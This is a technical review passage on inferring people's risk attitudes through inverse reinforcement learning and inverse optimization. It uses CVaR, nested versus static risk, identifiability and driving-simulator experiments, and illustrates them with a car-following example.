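Recent work assigns probabilities to parameter values instead of ruling values out with hard cuts. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) models how noise turns an optimal decision into the observed one and uses this model to construct a set of likely parameter values. An odd observation then makes some values less likely without permanently excluding them.

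Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) apply the same idea to risk measures in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They criticize earlier work, including the 2017 driving paper, for assuming that people's choices always agree with their risk preferences. Their learner starts by assigning equal probability to each measure in a finite list of candidates. The person chooses between two uncertain losses, such as two investment portfolios, and the learner updates the probabilities and selects the next question based on the answers so far. Liu, Liu and Wei prove that the learner converges on the right candidate at a nearly exponential rate in the number of questions.

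The candidates can include spectral measures, value-at-risk and measures of spread, some of which are not coherent. But the list must include the true measure, and every candidate is law-invariant, so none can represent caution about unknown odds. Liu and colleagues defend the finite list by noting that different measures often lead to the same choices, and that applications already sort drivers into a few types, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive. The pruning method, by contrast, can represent any polytopic envelope but has no tolerance for error.

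### Fixed outcomes, changing odds and vertices

Pruning also requires a finite list of disturbances that the learner and the demonstrator agree on. In the 2017 driving game, the most cautious participant backed off further than the fitted model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that this person overestimated how much the leader would slow down. Reweighting the listed outcomes cannot express that belief, so they suggest adding imaginary disturbances to the list, such as a lower speed for the leader. Singh and colleagues defend finite lists by arguing that people mainly worry about which maneuver the leader will make, and that risk attitude matters less for small variations within a maneuver.

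Because the learner never uses the true probabilities, its estimate also doesn't show how the envelope depends on them. The range from 0 to 0.4 describes the driver behind a leader that brakes 10% of the time. If the leader brakes 2% of the time instead, the CVaR driver's range shrinks to between 0 and 0.08, but the learner has no rule for shrinking its estimate.

A parametric method has such a rule. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a power-grid operator who guards against every distribution within a certain distance of the historical data. They use the KKT conditions to infer that distance from a single scheduling decision, assuming that the decision is exactly optimal and everything else about the problem is known. In the following-gap example, this kind of envelope would contain all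 braking probabilities within r of the true one, and a gap of 0.4 would imply r = 0.3. The learner could then predict the gap behind any leader, but the prediction would depend on the shape assumed for the envelope. For the leader that brakes 2% of the time, the learner would predict a gap of 0.32, while the CVaR driver keeps 0.08.

The last weakness is computational. Singh and colleagues predict actions by listing all the vertices of the estimate. With three disturbances the estimate is a polygon, and each cut adds at most one vertex. In higher dimensions a single cut can add many, and the product method raises the dimension quickly. Five disturbances and four features, as in the 2017 game, would give 20 products. Linear programming duality offers a way around the list. If the cuts have the form Σ_j a_k(j) q(j) ≤ b_k, the risk of an action u equals

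min μ + Σ_k b_k λ_k subject to λ_k ≥ 0 and μ + Σ_k λ_k a_k(j) ≥ g_j(x, u) for every j

The learner can minimize over u, μ and the λ_k together. If the costs are convex in u, this is a convex problem with one extra variable per cut, however many vertices the estimate has.

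## Inferring risk attitudes from sequences of decisions

A driver makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the risks of the next. A model of the driver's behavior has to specify how a risk measure applies to a sequence of costs. This choice doesn't matter for a risk-neutral demonstrator, because the expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each stage, but CVaR is not generally additive in this way.

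### Static and nested risk

Suppose a drive has two stretches. On each one the leader brakes hard with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and this costs the driver 1. A static risk measure applies once, to the total cost. The total is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of drives therefore contains all the drives that cost 2 and some that cost 1, so the static CVaR is

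(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1

A nested risk measure works backward, one stage at a time. At the start of the second stretch, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 1, because hard braking makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes. The nested measure treats this 1 as a certain cost, adds it to the cost of the first stretch, and takes the CVaR of the sum. The result is 2, the highest possible total, which occurs on one drive in a hundred. With ten stretches, the nested CVaR is 10, a total that occurs once in ten billion drives, while the static CVaR is about 2.8.

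The difference comes from the risk envelopes. At α = 0.1, static CVaR can raise the probability of a complete sequence of events by at most a factor of 10. Nested CVaR can raise probabilities by up to a factor of 10 at every stage, and so by up to a factor of 100 over two stages.

For costs Z₀, …, Z_T, the nested form is

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(Z_T) … ))

Each ρ_t is a coherent risk measure that takes into account what has happened up to stage t. Singh and colleagues adopt this form from a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński, on the grounds that risk assessments need it to remain rational over time, in the sense of being time-consistent. Time consistency means that if two plans have the same cost today, and the first will look at least as risky as the second tomorrow whatever happens in between, then the first must also look at least as risky today.

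Static CVaR violates this. Suppose the driver can drop far back before the second stretch, which removes the danger at a guaranteed cost of 0.3. The table gives the risk of each plan at α = 0.2.

| When the driver drops back | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only if the leader hasn't braked yet | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Only if the leader has braked | 1.10 | 0.90 |

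Under static CVaR, the best plan is to drop back only if the leader hasn't braked yet. Once the leader has braked, the drive is already among the worst fifth, so the second danger counts at its mean of 0.1, and dropping back isn't worth 0.3. But a driver who reaches that point and applies CVaR afresh to the rest of the drive gives the danger a risk of 0.5. Dropping back now looks better, and the driver abandons the plan without having learned anything unexpected. Under nested CVaR the best plan is always to drop back, and the driver never has a reason to change it. (The last row shows that nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR.)

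It isn't obvious whether static or nested risk describes people better. Muni, Taboga and colleagues prefer static risk in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) because it measures the tail of the total directly, while nested risk is harder to interpret and often leads to overly conservative behavior. Static risk also allows choices to depend on past costs, as they did for most of Lazzati and Metelli's participants. A nested measure can't represent such choices unless the state records those costs.

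### What each form costs to optimize

Nested risk is easy to optimize because it has a recursion like the ordinary one:

V(x) = min_u ρ(C(x, u, w) + V(x′))

An algorithm computes V backward from the last stage. The only extra work is solving a small linear program for each state and action to find the worst distribution in the envelope.

Static CVaR has no such recursion on the ordinary state, because the best action depends on the costs so far. The minimization formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gets around this by using a threshold v. For a fixed v, the demonstrator minimizes the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds v. This requires knowing only the current state and the remaining budget b, which starts at v and falls by each cost incurred. In the two-stretch example, the best threshold is 0.3. If the leader has braked, the budget is −0.7, so any further cost counts in full and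 the driver compares 0.3 for dropping back with an expected 0.1 for staying close. If the leader hasn't braked, the budget is still 0.3, so dropping back has no overshoot, while staying close has an expected overshoot of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

Bäuerle and Ott introduced the budget for CVaR in 2011, and recent work builds on it. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost in a similar way for other static risk measures. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, over a finite number of steps, backward computation finds the optimum and randomizing actions can't improve on it.

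The difficulty is that the budget is continuous. Muni and colleagues also point out that in Bäuerle and Ott's version the whole cost arrives at the end, which gives a learning algorithm little guidance before then. The algorithm's updates also converge to zero everywhere, whatever bounded guess of the values it starts from. They instead assign each step a cost for the overshoot it adds, and the updates then converge to the right values from any bounded guess. If the algorithm rounds the budget to a grid with spacing Δ, the error in the optimal CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, this bound is 190 times the spacing, so a very cautious agent needs a fine grid. In a small test with 5,000 budget levels, a simulated robot switched to a longer route away from craters as α fell.

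An alternative is to track the current risk level, which is easier to round because it always lies between 0 and 1. A 2015 algorithm did this and became the basis of much later work, but a 2023 paper found cases in which it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the step-by-step reweighting of outcomes. The reweightings chosen at different states and risk levels may not combine into a single reweighting of whole histories, in which case the algorithm underestimates the risk. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting α. The budget method avoids this limit because changing α only changes the starting budget, so Muni and colleagues obtain policies for all levels from one run.

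In IRL, the learner has to solve the demonstrator's problem again for every guess of the costs and the risk measure. With static CVaR, it would also have to infer the demonstrator's budget, which depends on both. The methods below that look several stages ahead use nested risk, so they don't need to infer a budget.

### Preparing and reacting

A sequence is also harder to observe than a single decision, because a plan includes a response to every possible event, but a demonstration shows only the response to the event that happened. Majumdar and colleagues deal with this by dividing the demonstrator's behavior into two phases, "prepare" and "react".

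In their model, the leader chooses a new maneuver every N time steps and keeps to it until the next choice. Before each choice, the driver prepares by moving to a position from which they can recover well. After it, they know the maneuver and react to it. The driver minimizes

cost of preparing + ρ(cost of reacting)

and considers only one future maneuver at a time. Within each phase nothing is uncertain. The learner uses this as follows:

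1. Divide the recording into prepare and react phases.
2. Infer the cost weights from the react phases with a standard IRL method. Risk attitude plays no part here, because the driver already knows the maneuver.
3. For each maneuver that did not occur, calculate how the driver would have reacted, by minimizing the inferred cost from the same position.
4. Use the costs of all the reactions, observed and reconstructed, to prune the risk envelope as for a single decision.

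Suppose the driver in the following-gap example can adjust the gap by s after the leader acts, at an extra cost of s². If the leader drives on, the driver closes up, for a total cost of (u − s)² + s². If the leader brakes, the driver falls back, for a total cost of (1 − u − s)² + s². The best adjustment corrects half the error in both cases, so the costs become u²/2 and (1 − u)²/2.

Now the learner sees a driver start at 0.4 and move 0.2 closer when the leader drives on. From the size of this adjustment, the learner infers that lagging and effort have equal weight, and it infers the weight on closeness in the same way from episodes with braking. It can then calculate that this driver would have fallen back by 0.3 if the leader had braked. The observed reaction has a cost of 0.08 and the reconstructed one a cost of 0.18. Pruning gives q ≤ 0.4, the same cut as before, although the leader never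 braked in this episode.

Majumdar and colleagues also describe a version that infers the costs and the envelope together. The optimality conditions are linear in the weights and in the products of weights and probabilities, so a linear program can still handle them. In their experiments, Majumdar and colleagues inferred the costs and the envelope in separate steps.

The method depends heavily on step 2, because an error in the weights affects every reconstructed reaction and then becomes part of a permanent cut. Such errors are likely if drivers look further ahead than the model assumes. A driver who is reacting to one maneuver may already be leaving room for the next, and this caution would show up in the weights as a dislike of closeness. The model also requires the driver to know when the next maneuver is due, so participants in the 2017 game saw a countdown. Majumdar and colleagues expect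 that without the countdown, cautious drivers might keep a large, constant gap instead of falling back just before each maneuver.

### Why looking further ahead is hard

In Singh and colleagues' model, the driver plans for T maneuvers in a row, carries out the first stage, and then plans again. With four possible maneuvers and T = 2, each plan covers 16 sequences.

Reconstruction no longer works in this setting because the driver's reaction to a maneuver that did not occur would depend on how they weigh the maneuvers after it. The learner needs this reaction to infer the risk envelope, but cannot calculate the reaction without already knowing the envelope.

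The following-gap example shows what this does to the mathematics. Suppose the leader drives on, and let u′ be the gap that the driver would have chosen for the next stretch if it had braked. If q is the braking probability that the driver plans for, the risk of u′ is

(1 − q)u′² + q(1 − u′)²

The risk of the whole plan includes another factor of q, because braking in the first stage is also uncertain. Both q and u′ are unknown, so the optimality conditions contain products of unknowns, such as q²u′. The average of two solutions to such equations is generally not a solution, which makes the problem non-convex. Linear programming no longer applies, and Singh and colleagues conclude that pruning is intractable here.

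### A likelihood method for several stages

Their alternative is to describe the envelope with a fixed number of parameters and look for the values that make the observed behavior most likely. The envelope is

Q_r = {q in the simplex : a_j·q ≤ m_j − r_j for j = 1, …, M}

The designer chooses the directions a_j of the faces in advance, and the learner fits the offsets r_j. The constant m_j is the largest value of a_j·q on the simplex. When r = 0 the envelope is the whole simplex, and increasing r_j pushes face j inward. Singh and colleagues call the method semi-parametric because it can represent any polytope with enough faces.

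For four maneuvers, "Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures" uses eight faces, which set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each maneuver. In the following-gap example, this means r₂ ≤ q ≤ 1 − r₁, and the driver who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.25 has r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0. These limits can describe CVaR exactly because its envelope consists of caps on individual probabilities. They can't express a cap of 0.4 on the combined probability of two maneuvers, which would require another face.

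The driver's possible actions also need simplifying, because turning costs into probabilities requires summing exp(−cost) over every possible plan. Singh and colleagues replace these plans with a finite set of control sequences, which they build by clustering the driver's recorded inputs. Each sequence specifies acceleration and steering for a whole stage and runs to the end of that stage whatever the leader does, so the modeled driver can respond to a new maneuver only when the next stage begins.

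The risk of a menu item u follows from a recursion like the one in maximum causal entropy IRL, with a coherent risk measure in place of the mean:

τ(u) = ρ_r(C(u, w) + softmin_{u′} τ(u′)), where softmin f = −log Σ exp(−f)

The last stage has no second term, so the driver chooses u with a probability proportional to exp(−β τ(u)). In the experiments, Singh and colleagues replaced the softmin above with an average that gives lower-cost items more weight, because it was numerically more stable. The two can differ considerably. If five items each have a cost of 2, the softmin gives about 0.4, while the average gives 2.

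The menu had 15 items for the first stage and 5 for the second. For each recorded segment and each guess of the parameters, the method requires 15 risk calculations at the first stage and 300 (15 × 4 × 5) at the second. A third stage with 5 items would require another 6,000. The method is therefore practical only for short look-aheads, which Singh and colleagues consider realistic because studies suggest that people don't plan far ahead under uncertainty.

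To fit the model, the learner matches each recorded segment to the nearest menu item and maximizes the likelihood jointly over r and the cost weights c. For c, fitting resembles ordinary maximum entropy IRL, except that the model averages features over the worst distribution in the envelope instead of the true one. For r, the learner uses the multipliers of the linear program, which measure how much the risk would fall if a face of the envelope moved inward.

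### What the likelihood method gains and loses

The main advantage is tolerance of noise. The distracted driver from before leaves a gap of 0.4 on 19 occasions and drifts to 0.3 once. For a gap u below 0.5, the risk is (u − q)² plus a term that doesn't depend on u, where q is now the upper end of the envelope. The choice probabilities therefore form a bell curve around q. If the menu of gaps is finely spaced, the most likely value of q is about the average gap, 0.395, whereas pruning would stay at 0.3.

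In exchange, Singh and colleagues give up both guarantees of the pruning method, so the fitted envelope may exclude part of the true one, and the predictions may not become correct even with more data. The likelihood can also have several local maxima, and at some points it has no gradient. They avoid such points by tightening faces that have become redundant and slightly perturbing the costs.

The two methods also treat missing evidence differently. On the ordinary road, the lower end of the driver's range has no effect on the gap, so pruning keeps every low braking probability. The likelihood method instead leaves the lower limit wherever the algorithm started, so a narrow fitted envelope doesn't necessarily mean that the driver is sure of the odds.

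The nested form also makes the inferred risk measure harder to interpret, because the learner infers it for one stage and its effect builds up over the stages. If a designer split each stage into two shorter ones, the same α would describe a more cautious driver, as in the two-stretch example where the nested CVaR reached the worst case. A fitted envelope therefore applies only to the stage length used to fit it. A demonstrator who minimizes static CVaR would also be hard to fit. In the two-stretch example, such a driver drops back after a quiet first stretch, which under nested CVaR implies an α below 1/3, but stays close after the leader has braked, which implies an α above 1/3. The learner would have to treat some of these choices as noise.

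### Fitting a curve instead of an envelope

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* takes a different route to a tractable problem. Ratliff and Mazumdar treat the rewards as known, fix the form of the risk model, and fit the few parameters of a curve f. The value z of an uncertain reward Y is the number that solves

E[f(Y − z)] = 0

The curve f weights each outcome by how far it lies above or below z. If f is a straight line through zero, z is the mean. If f weights shortfalls twice as heavily as surpluses, a coin toss between rewards of 0 and 1 has a value of 1/3.

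They pay particular attention to the S-shaped curves of prospect theory. With a square-root curve for both gains and losses, a 10% chance of losing 100 is only as bad as a certain loss of about 1.2. With ten equally likely outcomes, a law-invariant coherent measure would treat the same gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of 10 or more.

In a sequence, Y is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the next state, which makes the model nested. The learner finds the action values Q by repeating the update

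Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η E[f(R + γ max_{a′} Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a))]

The update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of values closer together. Suppose the slope of f always lies between ε and L, and the step size η is at most 1 and at most 1/L. If two sets of values differ by at most d, the update cancels at least a share ηε of the difference and adds back at most γ times what it cancels. Afterward they differ by at most (1 − η(1 − γ)ε)d. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.95, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the error shrinks tenfold about every 90 updates.

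To fit the curve, the learner also needs to know how the solution changes with the parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this derivative exists for almost all parameter values and solves a similar equation, which is also a contraction. The learner can then adjust the parameters by gradient descent to make the demonstrations more likely. The standard prospect curve violates the assumptions because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also use a smoothed version.

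Their first test used a grid world in which each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. The demonstrators were simulated agents with five risk profiles, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. The table gives the average total variation distance between the true and learned policies, which is 0 when the action probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The first three rows show the range over the five profiles, with 1,000 demonstrations each. The last two use 10,000 demonstrations from one agent.

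| Demonstrator's curve | Fitted curve | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Prospect | 0.015–0.047 |
| Smoothed prospect | Smoothed prospect | 0.010–0.013 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.0003–0.0022 |
| Prospect | Prospect | 0.015 |
| Prospect | Exponential | 0.054 |

The learned policy reproduced the agent's most likely path in every case, even with the wrong curve. In a separate test, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

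The second test simulated passengers in Washington, D.C., who decide every few minutes whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times came from real Uber data. The average distance was between 0.006 and 0.013 for prospect curves and about 0.001 for exponential ones.

In both tests, the learner was given the rewards, the discount factor and β. The results therefore show that gradient descent can find a matching policy when most of the model is known, but they provide no evidence about real people's risk attitudes.

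Singh and colleagues object that the right curve is hard to know in advance, and that every gradient step requires solving the demonstrator's planning problem, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Ratliff and Mazumdar reply that their parameters are easy to interpret as risk sensitivity and loss aversion, and criticize the 2017 method for not separating the reward from the decision model. Their own method separates them only by assuming the rewards are already known. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the error will distort the fitted curve, and a passenger who just dislikes waiting may look averse to risk.

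## Whether cost, belief and risk attitude can be told apart

A passenger who turns down a cheap ride with a long, uncertain wait may dislike waiting, or may dislike not knowing how long the wait will be. If both explanations predict the same choices in every situation the learner observes, more records of those situations won't show which is correct. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if any two of its values predict different behavior in at least one observed situation. Observing new kinds of situations can therefore make a parameter identifiable.

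### Harmless ambiguities

Under a coherent measure, multiplying all the costs by a positive factor or adding the same constant to them doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the learner can fix the scale and the zero point arbitrarily. If choices are noisy, doubling the costs has the same effect as doubling β, so the learner has to fix one of them.

A cost that depends on the disturbance but not on the driver's action can change the choice of a driver who isn't risk-neutral. The toll in the earlier example, which the driver pays only if the leader drives on, adds the same amount to the expected cost of every gap, so it doesn't change a risk-neutral driver's choice. For a driver with a wider envelope, it changes which end of the envelope gives the higher expected cost. To infer the envelope, a learner therefore needs to know even the costs that the driver's action can't affect.

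### A heavier cost or a wider envelope

In the following-gap example, let closeness under braking count k times as much as lagging, and let q be the highest braking probability in the driver's envelope. As long as braking is the worse outcome, the driver minimizes (1 − q)u² + qk(1 − u)², and the best gap satisfies

u/(1 − u) = k · q/(1 − q)

A gap of 0.4 fixes the right-hand side at 2/3, but many combinations of k and q give that value. The table shows three drivers who minimize CVaR and keep this gap behind a leader that brakes 10% of the time. The last column gives the largest guaranteed cost of lagging that each would accept to avoid a guaranteed closeness cost of 0.1, before weighting.

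| Weight k | CVaR level α | Gap, leader brakes 10% | Gap, leader brakes 30% | Guaranteed lag accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Changing the leader separates the three drivers only because CVaR determines how the envelope changes with the probabilities. If the envelope could take any shape behind the new leader, the new gap would add another equation but also another unknown q. The guaranteed trade does not depend on this assumption, because every coherent measure leaves guaranteed costs unchanged. A learner can therefore infer the costs from situations without uncertainty and the envelope from the rest, as Majumdar and colleagues did with the react phases of a drive.

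This works less well when the learner knows little about the shape of the cost function, because choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how a person ranks them. In the example, such choices were enough to find k because the designer had already chosen u² and (1 − u)². Someone who prefers a short delay to a long one, and no delay to either, may find the short delay almost as bad as the long one or hardly worse than none. Only choices involving chance can show which, but those choices also depend on the risk measure.

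### Separating the two by changing the probabilities

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, proved that a person's choices can identify both their cost function and their risk measure if the learner controls the outcome probabilities. In their model, each action leads to one of several states, and the person minimizes a spectral risk measure of the state's cost. The theorem requires a bounded spectrum and at least three states with different costs, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, for any two different pairs of cost function and risk measure, there are probabilities under which the pairs share no best action.

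Under CVaR, choices between rare delays can reveal a person's costs, and choices between more common delays can then reveal their risk attitude. Suppose no delay costs 0, a short delay costs c and a long delay costs 1. One route has a short delay with probability p₁, and another has a long delay with probability p₂. If both probabilities are below α, the CVaRs are p₁c/α and p₂/α, so α does not affect the choice. If α is above 2%, a person who is indifferent between a 2% chance of a short delay and a 1% chance of a long one must therefore have c = 0.5. If the chances rise to 50% and 20%, that person prefers the 20% chance of a long delay if α is above 0.4, and the 50% chance of a short delay if α is below 0.4.

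With only two cost levels, the action with the lowest probability of the higher cost is optimal whatever the costs and the spectral risk measure are, so choices give no information about the risk measure. A second theorem covers infinite sequences with nested risk, where the learner must also infer the discount factor.

These results assume that the person knows the probabilities and uses a law-invariant measure. They also assume that the learner can set any probabilities, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for a robot in traffic. They describe identifiability in IRL as largely unresolved for coherent measures in general.

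Curved utilities are hard to identify even when the reward is known. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's complete policy in one environment can be consistent with many utility functions. Two of these functions may share no optimal policy if the transition probabilities or the rewards change. If there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, the optimal policies for every combination of probabilities and rewards determine the utility function, but nobody could collect that much data.

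Lazzati and Metelli therefore provide one algorithm that tests whether a proposed utility function fits demonstrations from several environments, and another that finds a function that fits. The second algorithm compares the total rewards the demonstrator collected with those that would be optimal under the current guess. It then raises the utility of totals the demonstrator reached more often than that optimum would, and lowers the others. On real participants' answers from a single environment, this algorithm worked fastest with very large steps, which they attribute to the large number of functions that fit. They leave learning the reward and the utility together to future work.

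### Caution or a wrong estimate of the odds

If the demonstrator may also be wrong about the probabilities, the learner has a third unknown. The demonstrator in Singh and colleagues' model doesn't know the probabilities, so the envelope combines what the demonstrator believes, how unsure they are and how heavily they weigh bad outcomes. The table shows four drivers who all leave a gap of 0.4 behind a leader that actually brakes 10% of the time. The gap on the toll road again equals the lowest braking probability in the driver's envelope. The last column gives each driver's gap on the ordinary road after someone tells them the true probability.

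| Driver | Ordinary road | Toll road | Ordinary road, odds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.1, minimizes CVaR at α = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Believes 0.2, minimizes CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Believes 0.4, is risk-neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Considers 0.2 to 0.4, is cautious only about unknown odds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two tests together identify all four drivers, although the toll road alone doesn't separate the first two and telling people the odds alone doesn't separate the last two. The difference matters for a robot designed to help, because it can correct the third driver's mistake by sharing its information about the leader, whereas the first driver already knows the odds and still wants the larger gap.

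Sometimes the envelope shows that caution about known odds can't be the whole explanation. If a person applies CVaR, or any other law-invariant coherent measure, to correct probabilities, the envelope contains the true distribution (provided the outcomes can be divided into equally likely ones). The third driver's gap on the toll road rules out every braking probability below 0.4, including the true one. If the learner has the costs right and the driver made no error, the driver must be wrong or unsure about the odds.

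An envelope that contains the true distribution doesn't prove that the belief is correct. An estimated envelope may contain the true distribution only because no demonstration has excluded it yet. Even an exact envelope can contain it when the belief is wrong, as the second driver's envelope does: it runs from 0 to 0.4, which includes the true probability of 0.1.

Underestimating a danger can also look like a taste for risk. In a driving test by Chen and colleagues, participants didn't know how often the leader would brake. One kept up speed while rapidly closing in on the leader, and Chen and colleagues classified this driver as risk-seeking. But they attributed the episode to the driver's belief that the leader was unlikely to brake.

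An experimenter can avoid much of this confusion by telling people the probabilities, as Lazzati and Metelli did with their 15 participants. Where people might distrust or forget the numbers, the experimenter can measure their beliefs separately. For example, a driver could choose between a bet that pays $10 if the leader brakes and one that pays $10 with a stated chance, which the experimenter varies until the driver is indifferent. Both bets have the same two outcomes, so a driver with a single belief and a law-invariant measure picks the one that seems likelier. This isolates the belief, using the same feature that hid the risk measure in Cheng and colleagues' model.

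A second bet, on the leader driving on, shows how unsure the driver is. The third driver in the table would match the two bets with chances of 40% and 60%, which add up to 100%. The fourth would match them with chances of 20% and 60%, which add up to only 80%, and the shortfall reflects the width of the range.

### Comparisons and a reference measure

Observed decisions are often too few to determine a risk measure, and Li's inverse optimization supplements them with comparisons between pairs of losses and a reference measure as a first guess. For each loss X_j in the data, the algorithm chooses a risk value δ_j and a probability distribution y_j that supports it. It minimizes the largest difference between the values δ_j and the reference measure, subject to three conditions:

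- δ_i ≥ δ_j + y_j·(X_i − X_j) for every pair of losses, so that some convex risk measure has these values.
- δ_i ≤ δ_j whenever the person prefers X_i to X_j.
- If the person chose X_j from a set of options, no option in that set has a lower expected cost under y_j.

Li proves that this finite convex program finds the convex risk measure closest to the reference among those that fit the data. The program can be solved in polynomial time if the person's problem could be, under expected cost, and the reference measure is also tractable. Li also shows that the result can approach the true measure as the number of comparisons grows, but gives no rate of convergence.

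The learned measure depends heavily on the reference. Li measures closeness by the largest difference over all possible losses, and the difference between two distinct coherent measures grows without limit as the stakes rise. So if a coherent reference doesn't already fit the data, the learned measure can't be coherent. It departs from the reference at moderate stakes and stays a roughly constant distance from it at large ones. The learned measure also uses only distributions from the reference's envelope. For example, if the reference allows braking probabilities from 0 to 0.4, the program has no solution for a driver who hangs back by 0.5.

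Li tested the method on simulated investors with an exponential risk measure. The reference gave 20% weight to the mean and 80% to CVaR at α = 0.1. The learner saw one portfolio the investor had chosen from five assets. The table gives the average risk of three portfolios over 5,000 simulated markets, in percentage points on the investor's own measure, where lower is better.

| Investor | Portfolio from the reference | Portfolio from the learned measure | Investor's own choice |
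|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly risk-neutral | −10.07 | −12.10 | −12.93 |
| Very cautious | −2.61 | −2.68 | −3.09 |

The learned measure closed about 70% of the gap for the nearly risk-neutral investor, but only 15% for the very cautious one. The reference's envelope probably limited how cautious the learned measure could be. With real stock returns, the learned measure again did better than the reference on the days used for fitting. On the following 30 days the differences were small, and even some investors' own choices did worse than the reference portfolio. None of these tests used comparisons between pairs of losses, so they don't show how much such comparisons help.

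### Choosing the disturbances

A robot that drives the leading car can decide when to brake. Chen and colleagues use this control to steer the pruning method toward cuts in new directions. Their learner works as follows:

1. Store the directions of all cuts that have made the estimated envelope smaller.
2. For each possible disturbance, calculate the next state and draw random actions there, since the demonstrator's real action is still unknown. Compute the direction of the cut that each action would produce.
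3. Give the disturbance a higher score the less these directions resemble the stored ones.
4. Choose a disturbance at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

In one simulated run with three disturbances, the scores gave the disturbances probabilities of 51%, 31% and 17%. The learner drew the first, and the eighth demonstration then removed a region that ordinary sampling, in another run, had not explored after 47 demonstrations. On six simulated systems, the prediction error fell faster on average with score-based sampling than with ordinary sampling, and it varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues don't prove a faster rate, but the cuts remain valid because the optimality conditions hold no matter how the disturbance came about.

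Because people change their style between sessions, Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two versions on human drivers. They recorded a single session with ordinary sampling and checked afterward whether their scores would have favored the disturbances that led to useful cuts. Using the method live could also change the beliefs it is meant to measure. If the robot brakes more often because braking is informative, the driver has reason to expect more braking.

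### Designed questions

Cheng and colleagues' learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each a pair of cost function and risk measure. In every round it presents two actions with stated probabilities for each state. After the person chooses, the learner calculates each candidate's regret, which is the extra risk of the chosen action over the best one according to that candidate. After N rounds, the learner gives candidate ℓ the probability

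P(ℓ) ∝ exp(−η Σ_n regret_n(ℓ))

where the sum runs over the N rounds and η controls how quickly the learner abandons candidates that fit badly. To design the next question, it can take the two likeliest candidates and look for probabilities under which each considers the other's preferred action a bad mistake. Alternatively, it can average this criterion over pairs of candidates drawn according to their current probabilities.

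If the true candidate is on the list and the person always answers optimally, its probability provably converges to 1 when the questions are random. The evidence for designed questions comes from simulations. In the main test, the learner had 36 candidates and could choose from 500 questions. It took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true candidate with random questions, and far fewer with either kind of designed question. A larger η reduced the number of rounds further but made the learner more likely to settle on the wrong candidate. When Cheng and colleagues left the true measure off the list, the learner settled on the closest candidate with designed questions but did not settle on any candidate with random ones.

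If the learner already knows the costs, a single question can in principle identify which of several candidate risk measures a person uses. Cheng and colleagues prove that for L candidates there is a question with L options and 2L + 1 possible losses for which each candidate implies a different choice. For 36 candidates, the person would have to compare 36 options involving 73 possible losses, which nobody could do reliably.

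Cheng and colleagues simulated people who never made mistakes, and they leave suboptimal answers to later work. Their questions state the odds, which removes most of the confusion between belief and risk attitude. But because the odds are given, the answers can't show how cautious a driver will be when following another driver whose habits nobody has described.

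## Driving simulator and robot experiments

The main evidence about real people comes from two driving experiments with ten participants each. Majumdar and colleagues used a simple joystick game in 2017, and Singh and colleagues used a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals in 2018. In both, participants followed an erratic leader without knowing how likely it was to brake. The researchers fitted a risk envelope to part of each person's driving, then checked whether it predicted the rest better than a risk-neutral model did.

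### The joystick game

In the 2017 game, both cars had a base speed of 20 meters per second, and the joystick moved the follower forward, backward or sideways relative to that motion. The leader performed one of five maneuvers, chosen at random every two seconds.

| Leader's maneuver | Probability |
|---|---|
| Keeps the basic speed | 0.65 |
| Drives 5 m/s faster | 0.025 |
| Drives 7.5 m/s slower | 0.025 |
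| Drifts to one side at 2.5 m/s | 0.2 |
| Drifts to the other side at 2.5 m/s | 0.1 |

Majumdar and colleagues described the maneuvers to the participants but did not tell them the probabilities. The participants were asked to follow the leader as closely as possible. A bar on the screen showed a score that depended on their distance from the leader, and they knew that passing the leader would bring "significant penalties". Another bar counted down to the next maneuver.

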